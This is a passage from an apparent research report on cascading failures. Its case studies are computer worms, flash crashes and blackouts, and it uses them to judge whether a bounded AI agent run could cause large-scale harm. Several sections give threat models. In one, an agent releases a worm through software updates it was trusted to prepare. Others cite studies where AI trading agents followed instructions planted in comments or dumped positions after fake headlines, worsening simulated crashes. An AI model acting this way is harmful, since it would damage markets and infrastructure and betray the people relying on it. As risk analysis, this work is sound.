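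Each machine infected with Slammer sent copies of the worm to random addresses as fast as its internet connection allowed. An earlier worm, Code Red, had spread in a similar way in July 2001 and infected more than 359,000 machines, but it spent most of its time waiting for replies, which Slammer did not need. The number of machines infected with Slammer doubled about every 8.5 seconds, compared with every 37 minutes for Code Red.

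At that pace, one infected machine becomes 75,000 after just over 16 doublings, or a little more than two minutes. The real outbreak took longer because the copies competed for bandwidth. After about three minutes, the worm was trying more than 55 million addresses a second and could hardly go any faster, because parts of the network had no capacity left. Congestion slowed the simulated infections of Meloni and colleagues in much the same way. The worm still infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

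A machine with Slammer infected about seven others a minute at first. If each machine had kept up that rate for an hour without running out of targets, R would have been about 420. With R that high, the final-size formula predicts that practically every machine would be infected.

Many sites began to block Slammer's traffic within an hour, which is fast by ordinary standards. But an hour is more than 400 times as long as the worm's doubling time, and by then almost nothing was left to infect. Moore and colleagues concluded that the blocking relieved congestion but did nothing to limit the spread. Blocking was also unusually easy, because few essential services used the same kind of traffic. If the worm had travelled as ordinary web traffic, blocking it might have caused more disruption than the worm did.

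The figure of 75,000 infected machines is a minimum. The researchers saw 74,856 distinct addresses in the first half hour, but mistakes in the worm's random-number generator limited each copy to part of the internet, so some infected machines never contacted the monitored addresses. The mistakes protected few machines, if any, because the copies started from different points and together could reach almost every address.

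Slammer's traffic alone caused cancelled flights, failures in part of Bank of America's cash machine network, and trouble with the data-entry terminals of the emergency services in Bellevue, Washington. The worm was not designed to damage anything. Moore and colleagues give no total cost. SpaceDaily reported at the time that Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers, said a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of infected machines.

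The argument that catastrophe needs an adaptive opponent is weak for Slammer, which finished spreading before anyone had taken a countermeasure. It is stronger for a slower process like Code Red, which even at its early doubling rate needed about half a day to grow from one machine to its full size.

Moore and colleagues also concluded that fast worms threaten even rare software. Attackers had not thought it worthwhile to write a worm that scans random addresses for a program on 20,000 machines or fewer, because a random address would rarely belong to one of them. A worm as fast as Slammer could find all of those machines in under an hour, so having few vulnerable machines still limits the damage but no longer delays it much.

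### WannaCry

WannaCry was ransomware, a program that scrambles a computer's files and demands payment to restore them. It was also a worm that copied itself between Windows machines through a flaw in their file-sharing software, without users having to open or click on anything. It used a method from a US National Security Agency tool that an anonymous group had published four weeks earlier. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea for the attack. The operators collected some ransom payments, but the code spread without their help.

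The WannaCry worm affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries on 12 May 2017, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. BBC News' *NHS 'could have prevented' WannaCry ransomware attack* puts the whole outbreak at more than 150 countries. Much of the best evidence on the worm's effects comes from the National Health Service (NHS), although it was not a specific target.

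HuffPost's *NHS Cyber 'Wannacry' Attack Could Have Been Avoided With 'Basic' Security* reported from the audit that the attack hit 81 of England's 236 trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and 595 family doctors' practices. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. Many trusts with no infected machines lost services because staff had shut down or disconnected systems as a precaution. BBC News reports at least 6,900 cancelled appointments, while The Herald reports almost 19,500, including 139 potential cancer referrals. The lower figure covers cancellations that the NHS had identified, and the higher one adds an estimate of the follow-up appointments also lost.

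Cancelled cancer referrals could plausibly lead to deaths. In *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (2019), Ghafur and colleagues found no difference in deaths at the infected hospitals. They treated deaths as a crude measure of harm, and it could easily miss a few patients whose treatment came too late but would be less likely to miss a large number.

The outbreak's main phase ended by luck. Before scrambling any files, each copy of WannaCry tried to contact an unregistered web address and shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed the address in the code and registered it for about $11, as he often did to track infected machines. He did not know that this would switch the worm off. The National Audit Office says the kill switch was activated on the evening of 12 May, the day the attack began.

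It is not clear why WannaCry's creators put the address in the worm, and they could have left it out. Other people soon released versions without it, though these did much less damage. The worm was still circulating in August 2018, 15 months after whoever released the original had finished their part. That month, a variant stopped production at factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip maker.

A patch had been available for two months before the outbreak. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had sent critical alerts urging trusts to install it, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS trusts were warned about WannaCry cyber attack, NAO report finds*. Many trusts had not installed it, and the Department of Health had no formal way to check.

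The government later estimated that WannaCry cost the NHS £92 million, most of it for repairing and improving computer systems afterwards. Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018), an investigation in Wired, reports estimates of WannaCry's worldwide cost from $4 billion to $8 billion. Such figures usually come from models of lost business rather than from adding up victims' accounts, so they could be wrong by a large factor. Even the lowest estimate would have to be more than four times too high for WannaCry to fall below the $1 billion threshold.

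### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, six and a half weeks after WannaCry, computers across Ukraine began to display another ransom demand. Researchers called the new worm NotPetya because it resembled an older piece of ransomware, Petya. The demand was a pretence, because NotPetya damaged the machines in a way its operators could not reverse, and victims who paid did not recover their data.

NotPetya entered through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that a large share of Ukrainian companies used to file their taxes. The attackers had broken into the developer's systems and could add code to the program's updates. ESET, a Slovak security company, found a back door in the updates from 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. The back door gave the attackers fan-out, the ability to reach many companies at once.

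The worm then spread by itself from the computers that ran M.E.Doc through each company's network. It used the flaw that WannaCry had used, and it also collected passwords from the memory of infected machines. It was so destructive inside large companies because of these passwords. A fully patched machine was safe from the flaw, but the worm could still log in with an administrator's password, which it might find on a single neglected computer. Greenberg reports that NotPetya brought down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds.

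NotPetya reached hospitals, power companies, airports, banks and most government agencies in Ukraine. A senior Ukrainian official estimated that it had wiped 10% of the country's computers. It also spread through the internal networks of multinational companies with Ukrainian offices. Microsoft initially counted 12,500 infected machines in Ukraine and found infections in 64 other countries. That count was far too low, because one company, Maersk, later said it had rebuilt 49,000 machines.

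#### Maersk

Maersk, a Danish shipping company, then had nearly a fifth of the world's container shipping capacity. By Greenberg's account, the worm got in through one computer in Odesa, where a finance executive had asked the IT staff to install M.E.Doc, and spread through the company's offices around the world. Staff ran through the Copenhagen headquarters telling people to unplug their machines, but it took them more than two hours to disconnect the global network, and by then the worm had done most of its damage.

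Seventeen of Maersk's 76 port terminals were disrupted. The ships could still sail, but the terminals had lost the records of what was in the containers, and lorries queued for miles outside gates that would not open. The company could not take new bookings through its main website for days.

Maersk had backups, between three and seven days old, of most of its individual servers. It had no backup of its domain controllers, about 150 machines that recorded which users could access which systems. These machines continually copied their data to one another, so the company could lose any one of them without trouble, but nobody had planned for losing all of them at once. One survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken it offline before the worm arrived. Its connection was too slow to send the data to the recovery centre in England, so employees carried the data there by plane.

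Jim Hagemann Snabe, Maersk's chairman, told the World Economic Forum in January 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. He said employees working by hand had limited the drop in shipping volume to about 20% in the meantime. Maersk put its loss at $250 million to $300 million, or roughly $6,000 for each machine it rebuilt.

#### The $10 billion estimate

The usual figure for NotPetya's total damage is more than $10 billion. The figure comes from a White House assessment, which Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, confirmed to Greenberg after leaving the job. The White House's public statement in February 2018 said only that the damage ran to billions of dollars. The government has never published the calculation, so outsiders can't check what it included.

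The losses companies reported add up to much less. Greenberg lists about $870 million at the drug maker Merck, $400 million at FedEx, $384 million at the French building-materials company Saint-Gobain, $300 million at Maersk, $188 million at the food company Mondelez and $129 million at the consumer-goods company Reckitt Benckiser. These total about $2.3 billion. Smaller companies and Ukrainian institutions, most of which published nothing, would have to account for much of the rest. Company figures can also be too low. Merck, for example, later claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers.

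Another part of the gap may be losses among companies that the worm never touched. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) examines the customers of the companies that NotPetya hit, and finds that supply disruptions amplified the original fall in profits about fourfold. Four times $2.3 billion is about $9 billion, close to the White House figure. This comparison is rough, because a fall in profits is not the same as a repair bill and some of the lost sales went to competitors. But it suggests that $10 billion is a reasonable order of magnitude if the damage includes customers' losses.

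The uncertainty about NotPetya's total damage hardly affects whether it meets the $1 billion threshold in California's law. Six companies alone lost more than $2 billion, and the total would still exceed $1 billion if the White House estimate were nine times too high. NotPetya also looks like a "single incident" on almost any reading, because one set of attackers released one program through one supplier on one day. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey uses a threshold of $100 billion, ten times the White House estimate.

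Bossert told Greenberg that nobody had died because of the worm. It is hard to be sure, because the worm also shut down computers at hospitals in Ukraine and at a hospital network in Pennsylvania, and a delayed operation may kill someone weeks later. Still, there is no evidence of anything near the 50 deaths or serious injuries in the California law, let alone the 800 million deaths of the global threshold. The worm destroyed data but did not directly harm people, buildings or crops, and most of the companies it hit were working again within weeks.

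### Was NotPetya really undirected?

Anyone who accepts the consistency premise can object that NotPetya is poor evidence against it because the worm was the work of a state. The American and British governments attributed it to the Russian military in 2018, and in 2020 a US grand jury indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, for this and other attacks. Their unit had been attacking Ukrainian power companies and government bodies for years. On this view, NotPetya shows what a determined agent can do when it pursues a harmful goal across many contexts, which makes it a poor example of what a few hours of work can do.

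But the six officers did not direct NotPetya's spread. It had no channel for receiving their orders, and every copy followed the same fixed instructions. It even infected Rosneft, the Russian state oil company. The officers may well have been content to hurt foreign companies that did business in Ukraine, but they did not individually select Maersk's terminals or Merck's factories. The damage would have been the same if they had done nothing more from the afternoon of 27 June onward.

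The remaining objection is that the preparation was long. The attackers had access to M.E.Doc's updates by 14 April at the latest, more than ten weeks before the release, and must have spent some time getting it. To do the same, a bounded run would have to break in much faster or start with access, for instance because the agent's ordinary job was to prepare a software company's updates.

The other cases suggest that the length of preparation depends mostly on how the worm gets in. Morris wrote his program alone in about a month as a student. Slammer's author only had to write 376 bytes to exploit a flaw that was already public. Both worms relied on flaws that many machines shared, and neither required secret access to a trusted supplier. NotPetya did require such access, but its creators did not have to invent a way to spread inside a network, because the NSA tool was public by April and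 a program for collecting passwords had been available for years.

The objection therefore somewhat weakens a claim about likelihood. The most costly of the four worms also had the most patient authors, and four cases are too few to tell whether that is a coincidence. The objection does much less to weaken the claim that harm can continue and grow without anyone pursuing it, because that claim is about what happens after the release. We also can't estimate from these cases how often an agent would release something like this without wanting to, since even Morris, who did not want the damage, wanted his worm to spread.

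### What limited the damage

Each worm could infect only machines with particular weaknesses. Slammer infected nearly every machine it could, and it stopped growing mainly because so few were left. WannaCry probably did not get that far, because so many of the world's computers ran Windows and the kill switch stopped it on the first day.

NotPetya spread mainly to machines that an infected computer could reach on its own network, and did not try random addresses across the internet as WannaCry did. R must have been very high inside a company, but it was probably far below 1 between companies with no connection to each other. A company in Brazil with thousands of vulnerable machines was safe if no network connection led there from Ukraine. NotPetya also restarted each infected machine after about an hour, usually leaving it unusable, which limited the time the worm had to reach another network.

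Microsoft had patched the relevant flaws about six months before Slammer, two months before WannaCry and three and a half months before NotPetya, which reduced the number of targets in each outbreak. Patching protects the machines that get it but does little for the rest against a fast worm. When a worm tries random addresses, halving the number of vulnerable machines halves R. If Slammer's R was about 420 before anyone responded, patching half of the remaining vulnerable machines would have reduced it to 210. Administrators would have had to patch more than 99.7% of them to bring R below 1. Defences that cut the time each machine spends infecting others can achieve more if they are automatic, and Moore and colleagues called for such defences.

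Coding errors limited the damage less than one might expect. Morris's mistake caused the harm, though it also drew attention to the outbreak. Slammer's faulty random number generation mainly made infections harder to count. WannaCry's kill switch was the only flaw that clearly saved a great many machines, and another author could easily avoid it.

Backups did not slow any of the worms, but they largely determined how long the damage lasted. They work well when machines fail separately. Maersk's domain controllers were backups of one another, and this arrangement failed because NotPetya reached nearly all of them on the same day.

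Two of the four worms, Morris and Slammer, did very little to each machine they infected. Experts told the GAO that a few changes to the Morris worm would have let it erase files, or quietly alter them for weeks. Weaver made a similar remark about Slammer. In both cases the worm's author chose to limit the damage, whereas NotPetya's authors designed it to destroy data.

A worm that destroys machines can limit its own spread, because a wrecked machine can't infect others. A fast worm can avoid this problem by waiting briefly before it does damage. Slammer reached nearly all its targets within ten minutes, and NotPetya's delay was usually longer than that. Nothing in the theory rules out a worm with Slammer's speed and NotPetya's effect on each machine.

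Such a worm could plausibly cost far more than $10 billion. Whether it could kill large numbers of people depends much more on how quickly hospitals, power companies and food suppliers could recover, and Maersk's ten-day recovery may be too encouraging an example. Maersk had several hundred people at its recovery centre, including about 200 consultants from Deloitte, and its staff bought new laptops from nearby shops. The consultants and laptops came from organisations that the worm had not disabled. A worm that reached most companies at once would leave each of them with far less outside help.

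## Case reports: flash crashes and other market cascades

A market crash is a cascade in which falling prices force some traders to sell, and it can be over in minutes. Unlike a computer network, a market has an exchange that can halt trading for everyone at once and cancel some of the trades afterwards.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and largely recovered within about half an hour. The staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the afternoon in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Prices had already been falling that day because of worries about Greek government debt.

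At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a large investor began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. E-minis are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor used a program that sold 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The program would sell 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 were traded, and 4,500 if that volume rose to 50,000.

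That rule works well when high volume means many buyers. On 6 May, many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and try to hold very little. They soon tried to get rid of the contracts, selling many of them to one another. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but together bought only about 200 more than they sold. Volume was very high, so the program kept selling quickly even though hardly anyone wanted to keep the contracts.

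Other buyers were leaving the market, as many trading firms had systems that paused automatically when prices moved too sharply. Offers to buy E-minis fell to less than 1% of that morning's level, and the price dropped by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise, even though the investor's program was still running. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reported that one firm only sold from 2:32 to 2:51, so the recovery began about five minutes before the selling ended.

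Individual shares fell furthest after the pause. With so few buyers left, some orders were filled at placeholder prices that dealers had never expected anyone to accept, and a few shares in large companies sold for a cent. Most prices were back near their earlier levels by 3 p.m. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices over 60% away from their levels a few minutes earlier. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, put the value briefly erased at nearly $1 trillion. That is about a thousand times California's legal threshold, but most of it was a paper loss that lasted less than an hour.

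### Was the sell order the cause?

The order was large, but its 75,000 contracts were only about 4% of an average day's E-mini volume in 2009. Researchers disagree about how much of the crash the order caused.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) used records of every E-mini transaction on 6 May and the three days before. They describe the crash as an event in which a large automated program sold rapidly, and they found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. On this account, a program following its instructions and traders behaving as usual were together enough to produce the crash.

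*The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* puts more weight on how trading was split between markets. Some traders normally buy in one market and sell in another when prices differ. If they stop, selling pressure in one market no longer reaches buyers in the others.

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, accept that a large order set off the flurry of trading, but they think the market was already unusually prone to amplify it. They base this on an estimate of how many price changes were triggered by earlier ones.

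### How much trading does trading trigger?

Filimonov and Sornette used a Hawkes process, a model that seismologists also use for aftershocks. Each price change temporarily raises the chance of another. The expected rate of price changes at time t is

μ + Σ nβe^(−β(t − tᵢ))

where μ is the rate due to outside news, the sum runs over all past price changes at times tᵢ, and β sets how quickly their influence fades. Adding up the influence of one price change over all later time gives n, the average number of further changes that it directly triggers. So n is the reproduction number R, with price changes as the cases. By the formula for spread below the threshold, one outside event leads to 1/(1 − n) price changes on average, including itself. That is 1.4 at n = 0.3, 5 at n = 0.8 and 20 at n = 0.95.

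In "Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets" (2012), Filimonov and Sornette estimated n, the average number of further price changes that each price change directly triggers. They fitted a Hawkes model to 24 million price changes in E-mini S&P 500 futures, in windows of 10 to 30 minutes. Their estimate of n was about 0.3 from 1998 to mid-2000 and between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007, and they attribute the rise to automated trading. On 6 May 2010, the day of the flash crash, n climbed from an average of 0.72 to a peak of 0.95. It stayed at its normal level on 27 April 2010, when a cut to Greece's credit rating caused a comparable fall in the market.

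By their account, n was already above its 95th percentile at about 2:30, before the order began. This is suggestive but not strong evidence, because an ordinary trading day with a reading every five minutes would have about four that high.

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, disputed Filimonov and Sornette's finding that n had risen. They allowed the influence of a price change to fade much more slowly and fitted the model to two months of data at a time. They found n close to 1 from 1998 to 2011. To explain the difference, they simulated markets with n fixed at 1 in which reactions became faster over the years, and analysed them in 30-minute windows. The estimates were below 1 and rose steadily, as Filimonov and Sornette's had, because more of each reaction fitted inside the window as reactions sped up.

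Long windows have the opposite problem. In *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, Filimonov and Sornette (2013) simulated events that did not trigger one another but arrived at a rate that sometimes changed. When they fitted the Hawkes model to these events, the fit attributed the busy periods to chain reactions and gave an n near 1, although the true value was 0.

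Recent work has not settled the matter. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) gives a branching ratio of about 0.80 for data from the Chicago exchange. Lee (2026), in *Event definition and the branching ratio*, studied eight heavily traded US shares and found that about half of the recorded changes in the best available price lasted less than a millisecond. Most of these arose because quotes from different exchanges reached the combined feed at slightly different times. Leaving these short-lived changes in the data roughly tripled the model's estimate of triggering within one second.

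*Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (Sornette, 2026) describes a problem that matters more for crashes, which is that the standard method can miss a short burst in which n exceeds 1. In simulations where n was normally 0.65 but briefly rose to 1.35, the typical estimate was 0.96. A peak estimate of 0.95 could therefore hide several minutes in which n was above 1 and trading sustained itself. Nobody can tell from the 2010 estimate whether that happened. Even a perfect estimate of n would not give the size of the fall, because in Filimonov and Sornette's model a tiny rise and a huge drop each count as one price change.

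### Forced selling

Borrowing lets us measure the feedback more directly, counting dollars as the cases. Suppose a trader puts up $10, borrows $90 and buys $100 of an asset. A 10% fall would wipe out the trader's own money, so the lender or exchange sells the position before that happens. The sale pushes the price down and brings other borrowers closer to having their positions sold too.

Suppose that every $100 million of sales lowers the price by 1%, and that every 1% fall forces another $60 million of sales. Then R is 0.6. An initial sale of $100 million leads to $60 million more, then $36 million, and so on to a total of $250 million, and the price falls by 2.5% instead of 1%. If half the buyers withdraw, the same $100 million might lower the price by 2%. That would force another $120 million of sales, so R would be 1.2. Each round would then be larger than the last until few indebted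 traders remained or new buyers arrived.

### The crypto crash of October 2025

On 10 October 2025, a surprise announcement of US tariffs on Chinese imports set off a crash in cryptocurrencies. According to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026), exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions held with borrowed money within 24 hours, and Bitcoin fell 18% from its record high. The $19 billion is the size of the positions, so the traders' own losses were smaller.

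Researchers usually have to infer forced sales from prices and volumes, but they can observe them on Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes its trades. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, used the exchange's records to measure both factors in the example above. In the first half hour of the crash, every $100 million of forced Bitcoin sales lowered the price by about 0.33%, and every 1% fall forced about $59 million of sales. Multiplying these gives an R of about 0.2. Nearly 88% of the forced selling after the crash began came in those 30 minutes.

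With an R of 0.2, $100 of forced selling grows to only $125. If this estimate is right, the crash was large because the shock was large and hit many positions directly, and the chain reaction added little. Over the next 50 minutes, each dollar sold moved the price about six times as much as before, but most of the vulnerable positions were already gone. If selling had moved the price that much in the first half hour, when vulnerable positions were denser, R would have been about 1.2.

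Garcia Seuma also checked R by comparing the $644 million of forced sales on the order book in the first half hour with the eventual total of $733 million. This gives an R of 0.12, but it counts everything in that half hour as the initial shock. Exchanges can close positions within seconds, so some of the $644 million was probably already part of the chain reaction. The first estimate avoids this problem. But both estimates cover only one exchange, and forced sales on one exchange lower prices on the others. Garcia Seuma acknowledges that R for the whole system could be higher. His earlier *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) notes that Binance, a larger exchange, no longer publishes the records that would help measure it.

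Hyperliquid limited the feedback partly by design. A reserve fund took over 63% of the forced sales before they reached the market. In the worst minute, it took $576 million of the $641 million in forced sales. The exchange also used auto-deleveraging, which closes profitable traders' positions to cover what losing traders cannot pay. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) reports about $2.05 billion of such closures across 75 cryptocurrencies that day, concentrated in five minutes. Auto-deleveraging protects the exchange at the expense of traders who had done nothing wrong, some of whom may have relied on those positions to offset losses elsewhere.

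### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital had a costly software failure that did not set off a chain reaction. Knight had left an unused function in the program that sent its customers' orders to exchanges. After staff installed new code incorrectly, some customer orders activated the old function, which kept sending more orders because it could not detect when a customer's order had been filled.

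The SEC found that the program turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes. Knight's risk-monitoring tool could not stop orders when the firm exceeded its own limits, according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, so trading continued while staff looked for the fault. When they stopped the program, Knight held $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own. It lost more than $460 million closing these positions.

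Knight's program is a close match for a harmful bounded run. It worked without supervision for less than an hour, had no lasting goal and did something nobody wanted. But the harm grew roughly in proportion to running time. The program built up unwanted positions at an average of about $150 million a minute, and those positions stopped growing when it stopped. This was fan-out across 154 stocks. Other traders had no reason to repeat Knight's mistake, and many made money from it.

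The harm from the 2010 sell program was much less proportional to the program's activity. The program sold by the same rule throughout its run, yet the price collapsed for a few minutes in the middle and recovered while the program was still selling. Switching it off at 2:44 might have prevented the worst of the crash, but doing so at 2:50 would have made little difference.

### AI traders that act alike

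Knight's rivals were safe partly because they ran different software, but AI trading agents may use the same few models and news feeds. Wang and Saxena write that the broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with AI agents by September 2026, and that the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that such agents could trigger a market meltdown.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each decision that simply responded to a gap between the price and the asset's true value, and compared what was left. If the average correlation between traders is ρ and the variance of each one is σ², the variance of the average of N traders is

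(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Only the first term shrinks as traders join. In the data, the second term was 0.010, about half of a single model's variance of 0.021. The errors of even an unlimited number of these models would therefore cancel out only about as well as those of two independent traders. More capable models were more alike, and whether the same company had built them made no significant difference.

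Agreement among traders can be useful when their information is accurate. In a market simulated by Ross and colleagues, replacing random traders with AI ones kept the price closer to the true value. The researchers then showed every agent comments that all put the asset's worth at 25% to 30% below its displayed value. When every trader was an AI, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. The comments also included instructions to trade on the lower value, so part of this result came from agents following bad instructions rather than making the same mistake of judgement.

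Wang and Saxena tested three models from different companies, and all three sold their whole position after one fake headline. They did the same after the fake press release that had cost Emulex $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes in 2000, when no language models were trading. In a simulated market with 400 agents based on these decisions, the fake headline caused a crash in every run. In a separate test with no false news, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash the size of the 2010 flash crash from 9.2% to 17.3%.

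The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks did not start in any of 300 runs with the fake headline. Automatic halts that did not wait for a model's decision, combined with firm loss limits outside the model, removed both effects. Wang and Saxena inspected the code of seven trading systems, and none had such loss limits.

A single run could therefore start a crash by publishing one false story. The story would reach many traders directly, and their selling could set off a cascade among others, without any agent intending a crash. But the simulation results depend on how many AI traders are included and who else is trading. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) also found substantial differences between model families, which would weaken herding in a market that used many families. *Agentic Trading* (May 2026), a survey, found no studies of how large numbers of AI agents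 affect markets.

### When a crash does lasting harm

A crash that reverses within an hour still hurts anyone who had to sell at the bottom, though much of what they lose goes to the buyers. The wider economy suffers much more when firms can no longer pay their debts.

If a firm has $100 billion of assets and $95 billion of debt, a 6% fall in the value of its assets leaves it owing $1 billion more than it owns, on paper. If prices recover in 20 minutes, its lenders may never notice. But if the lenders demand repayment that afternoon and the firm has to sell at the low price, the loss is permanent, and the lenders bear part of it. They may then lend less to other companies, including ones that never traded the asset. Those companies cut spending or fail, which is a second and much slower cascade.

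Knight's loss pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). So one bad run can ruin a firm in under an hour. To damage credit widely, a run would have to ruin a firm that owed money to many others, or several firms at once. Trading halts and cancelled trades help when prices have temporarily diverged from the assets' value, but much less when money is missing, as it was when the crypto exchange FTX became insolvent in November 2022 and prices fell across the market.

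Governments and central banks have far more time to respond to a credit cascade than to a flash crash, and they can lend to firms or take them over, but they may still not contain it. Filimonov and Sornette date the first warning of the subprime mortgage crisis to February 2007, 19 months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. The authorities had time to act, but they did not know which firms held the losses and had not agreed who should pay for them.

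## Case reports: blackouts and mass software failures

When a power line stops carrying electricity, the electricity instantly shifts to other routes. Grid operators may therefore have only an hour or a few seconds to contain a cascade, compared with the months authorities may have to contain a credit crisis.

### How a grid cascade works

Electricity reaches customers over many lines at once, and physics determines how much each line carries. Suppose three similar lines can each carry 100 megawatts (MW) and each is carrying 60. If one fails, the other two carry 90 each and customers notice nothing. If a second fails, the last line has to carry 180 MW, which is 80 more than its limit. Operators try to keep a grid "N-1 secure", meaning it can lose any one component without overloading the rest. After such a loss they need time to restore the margin, and another component may fail before they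 do.

Automatic protection can then spread the disturbance. Relays on each major line measure voltage and current, and open the line's circuit breakers when a high current and low voltage indicate a short circuit. A severe overload can produce similar readings, so a relay may disconnect a line that has no fault. Generators also disconnect automatically to protect themselves from swings that could damage them. These automatic disconnections are called "trips". In a cascade, each trip worsens the readings elsewhere and causes more trips.

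### North America, 14 August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut power to an area with about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces its start to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy lost three major lines between 3:05 and 3:42 p.m. after they touched overgrown trees. The first was carrying only 44% of its rated load. Its loss pushed more current onto the other two, which failed at 88% and 93% of their ratings.

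FirstEnergy's operators knew almost nothing about this because their alarm software had stopped working shortly after 2:14. It had stalled while processing one alarm, and incoming data piled up behind it. When the main server failed at 2:41, its software, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server at 3:08 and saw every program running, but the alarms were still frozen, and nobody checked with the control room. The operators first told the technicians about the missing alarms at 3:42, after the third line had gone out of service.

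A neighbouring utility phoned three times about one of the lines, and staff at a nuclear plant called about what looked like line failures nearby. The operators had no alarms to match these reports and did not connect them. Once they understood the problem, they decided against a full restart of the system because the grid already looked precarious and a restart would have left them with even less information.

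A fourth major line tripped just before 4:06, an hour after the first, although it had not touched a tree. The overload on it gave the same reading as a distant short circuit, so the relay disconnected the line, as designed. Lines kept tripping for the next three minutes, but the grid settled after each loss. Then two more major lines tripped within eight seconds, and the power flowing from Michigan into northern Ohio jumped from 200 MW to 2,300 MW. Surges ran around Lake Erie through New York and Ontario, tripping more lines. By 4:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power stations had shut down.

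The reproduction number R must have been far above 1 for those last few minutes, although for most of the previous hour it had been low enough that the failures came one at a time. The Task Force concluded that people cannot stop such a cascade once it has started, but that better preparation could have prevented this one. FirstEnergy's area had no equipment that automatically cuts off some customers when voltage falls. The Task Force's modelling indicated that such equipment might have relieved the Ohio lines before the failure spread to other states.

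The collapse stopped because surges weaken with distance, denser and higher-voltage networks to the south and west absorbed them, and breakers then separated the Northeast from the rest of the eastern grid. Most of New England kept its power because supply and demand happened to balance there.

Parts of the United States waited four days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the US cost ran from $4 billion to $10 billion, so even the lowest is four times the $1 billion threshold in California's law. Nobody intended the blackout. A stalled program and untrimmed trees were enough to cause it on a grid that was already under strain.

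### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The blackout of 28 April 2025 spread through rising voltage. Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power holds the voltage down, while lightly loaded lines supply it and push the voltage up. According to the trade publication Enlit, some Spanish power stations were absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose when they disconnected. The higher voltage then caused other stations that were absorbing reactive power to disconnect, which raised the voltage further.

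ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published the findings of a 49-member expert panel in March 2026. According to its briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the grid had little room for error by midday. Power had been swinging back and forth across it. Spanish and French operators calmed the swings by sending less power to France and switching on more lines, but this left lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Spain allowed its main grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, and power stations disconnect at only slightly higher voltages.

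Three other defences against high voltage were weak. Most of Spain's renewable plants adjusted their reactive power to their output rather than to the voltage. Several conventional stations absorbed less reactive power than the operators expected. Spain also had large coils for absorbing reactive power, but staff had to switch them on by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of their capacity was in use.

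The table combines the panel's sequence with two later times from ESIG's workshop slides, *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), and the trade site Digital Substation.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generation of 355 MW disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants delivering 727 MW disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants delivering 928 MW disconnect in five provinces |
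| 12:33:19 | The Iberian grid falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link stops sending power to France |
| 12:33:29 | The blackout is complete |

The first loss was only about 1.4% of the 25,638 MW of demand that Spain eventually lost, far less than the random 39% loss that the interdependent-network model requires at ordinary levels of connection. The voltage on the main grid beside the first transformer to trip was 418 kilovolts, well within Spain's limit. The operators had calculated that morning that the grid was N-1 secure. As in Watts's model, no one could have predicted from the trigger alone how far the failure would go.

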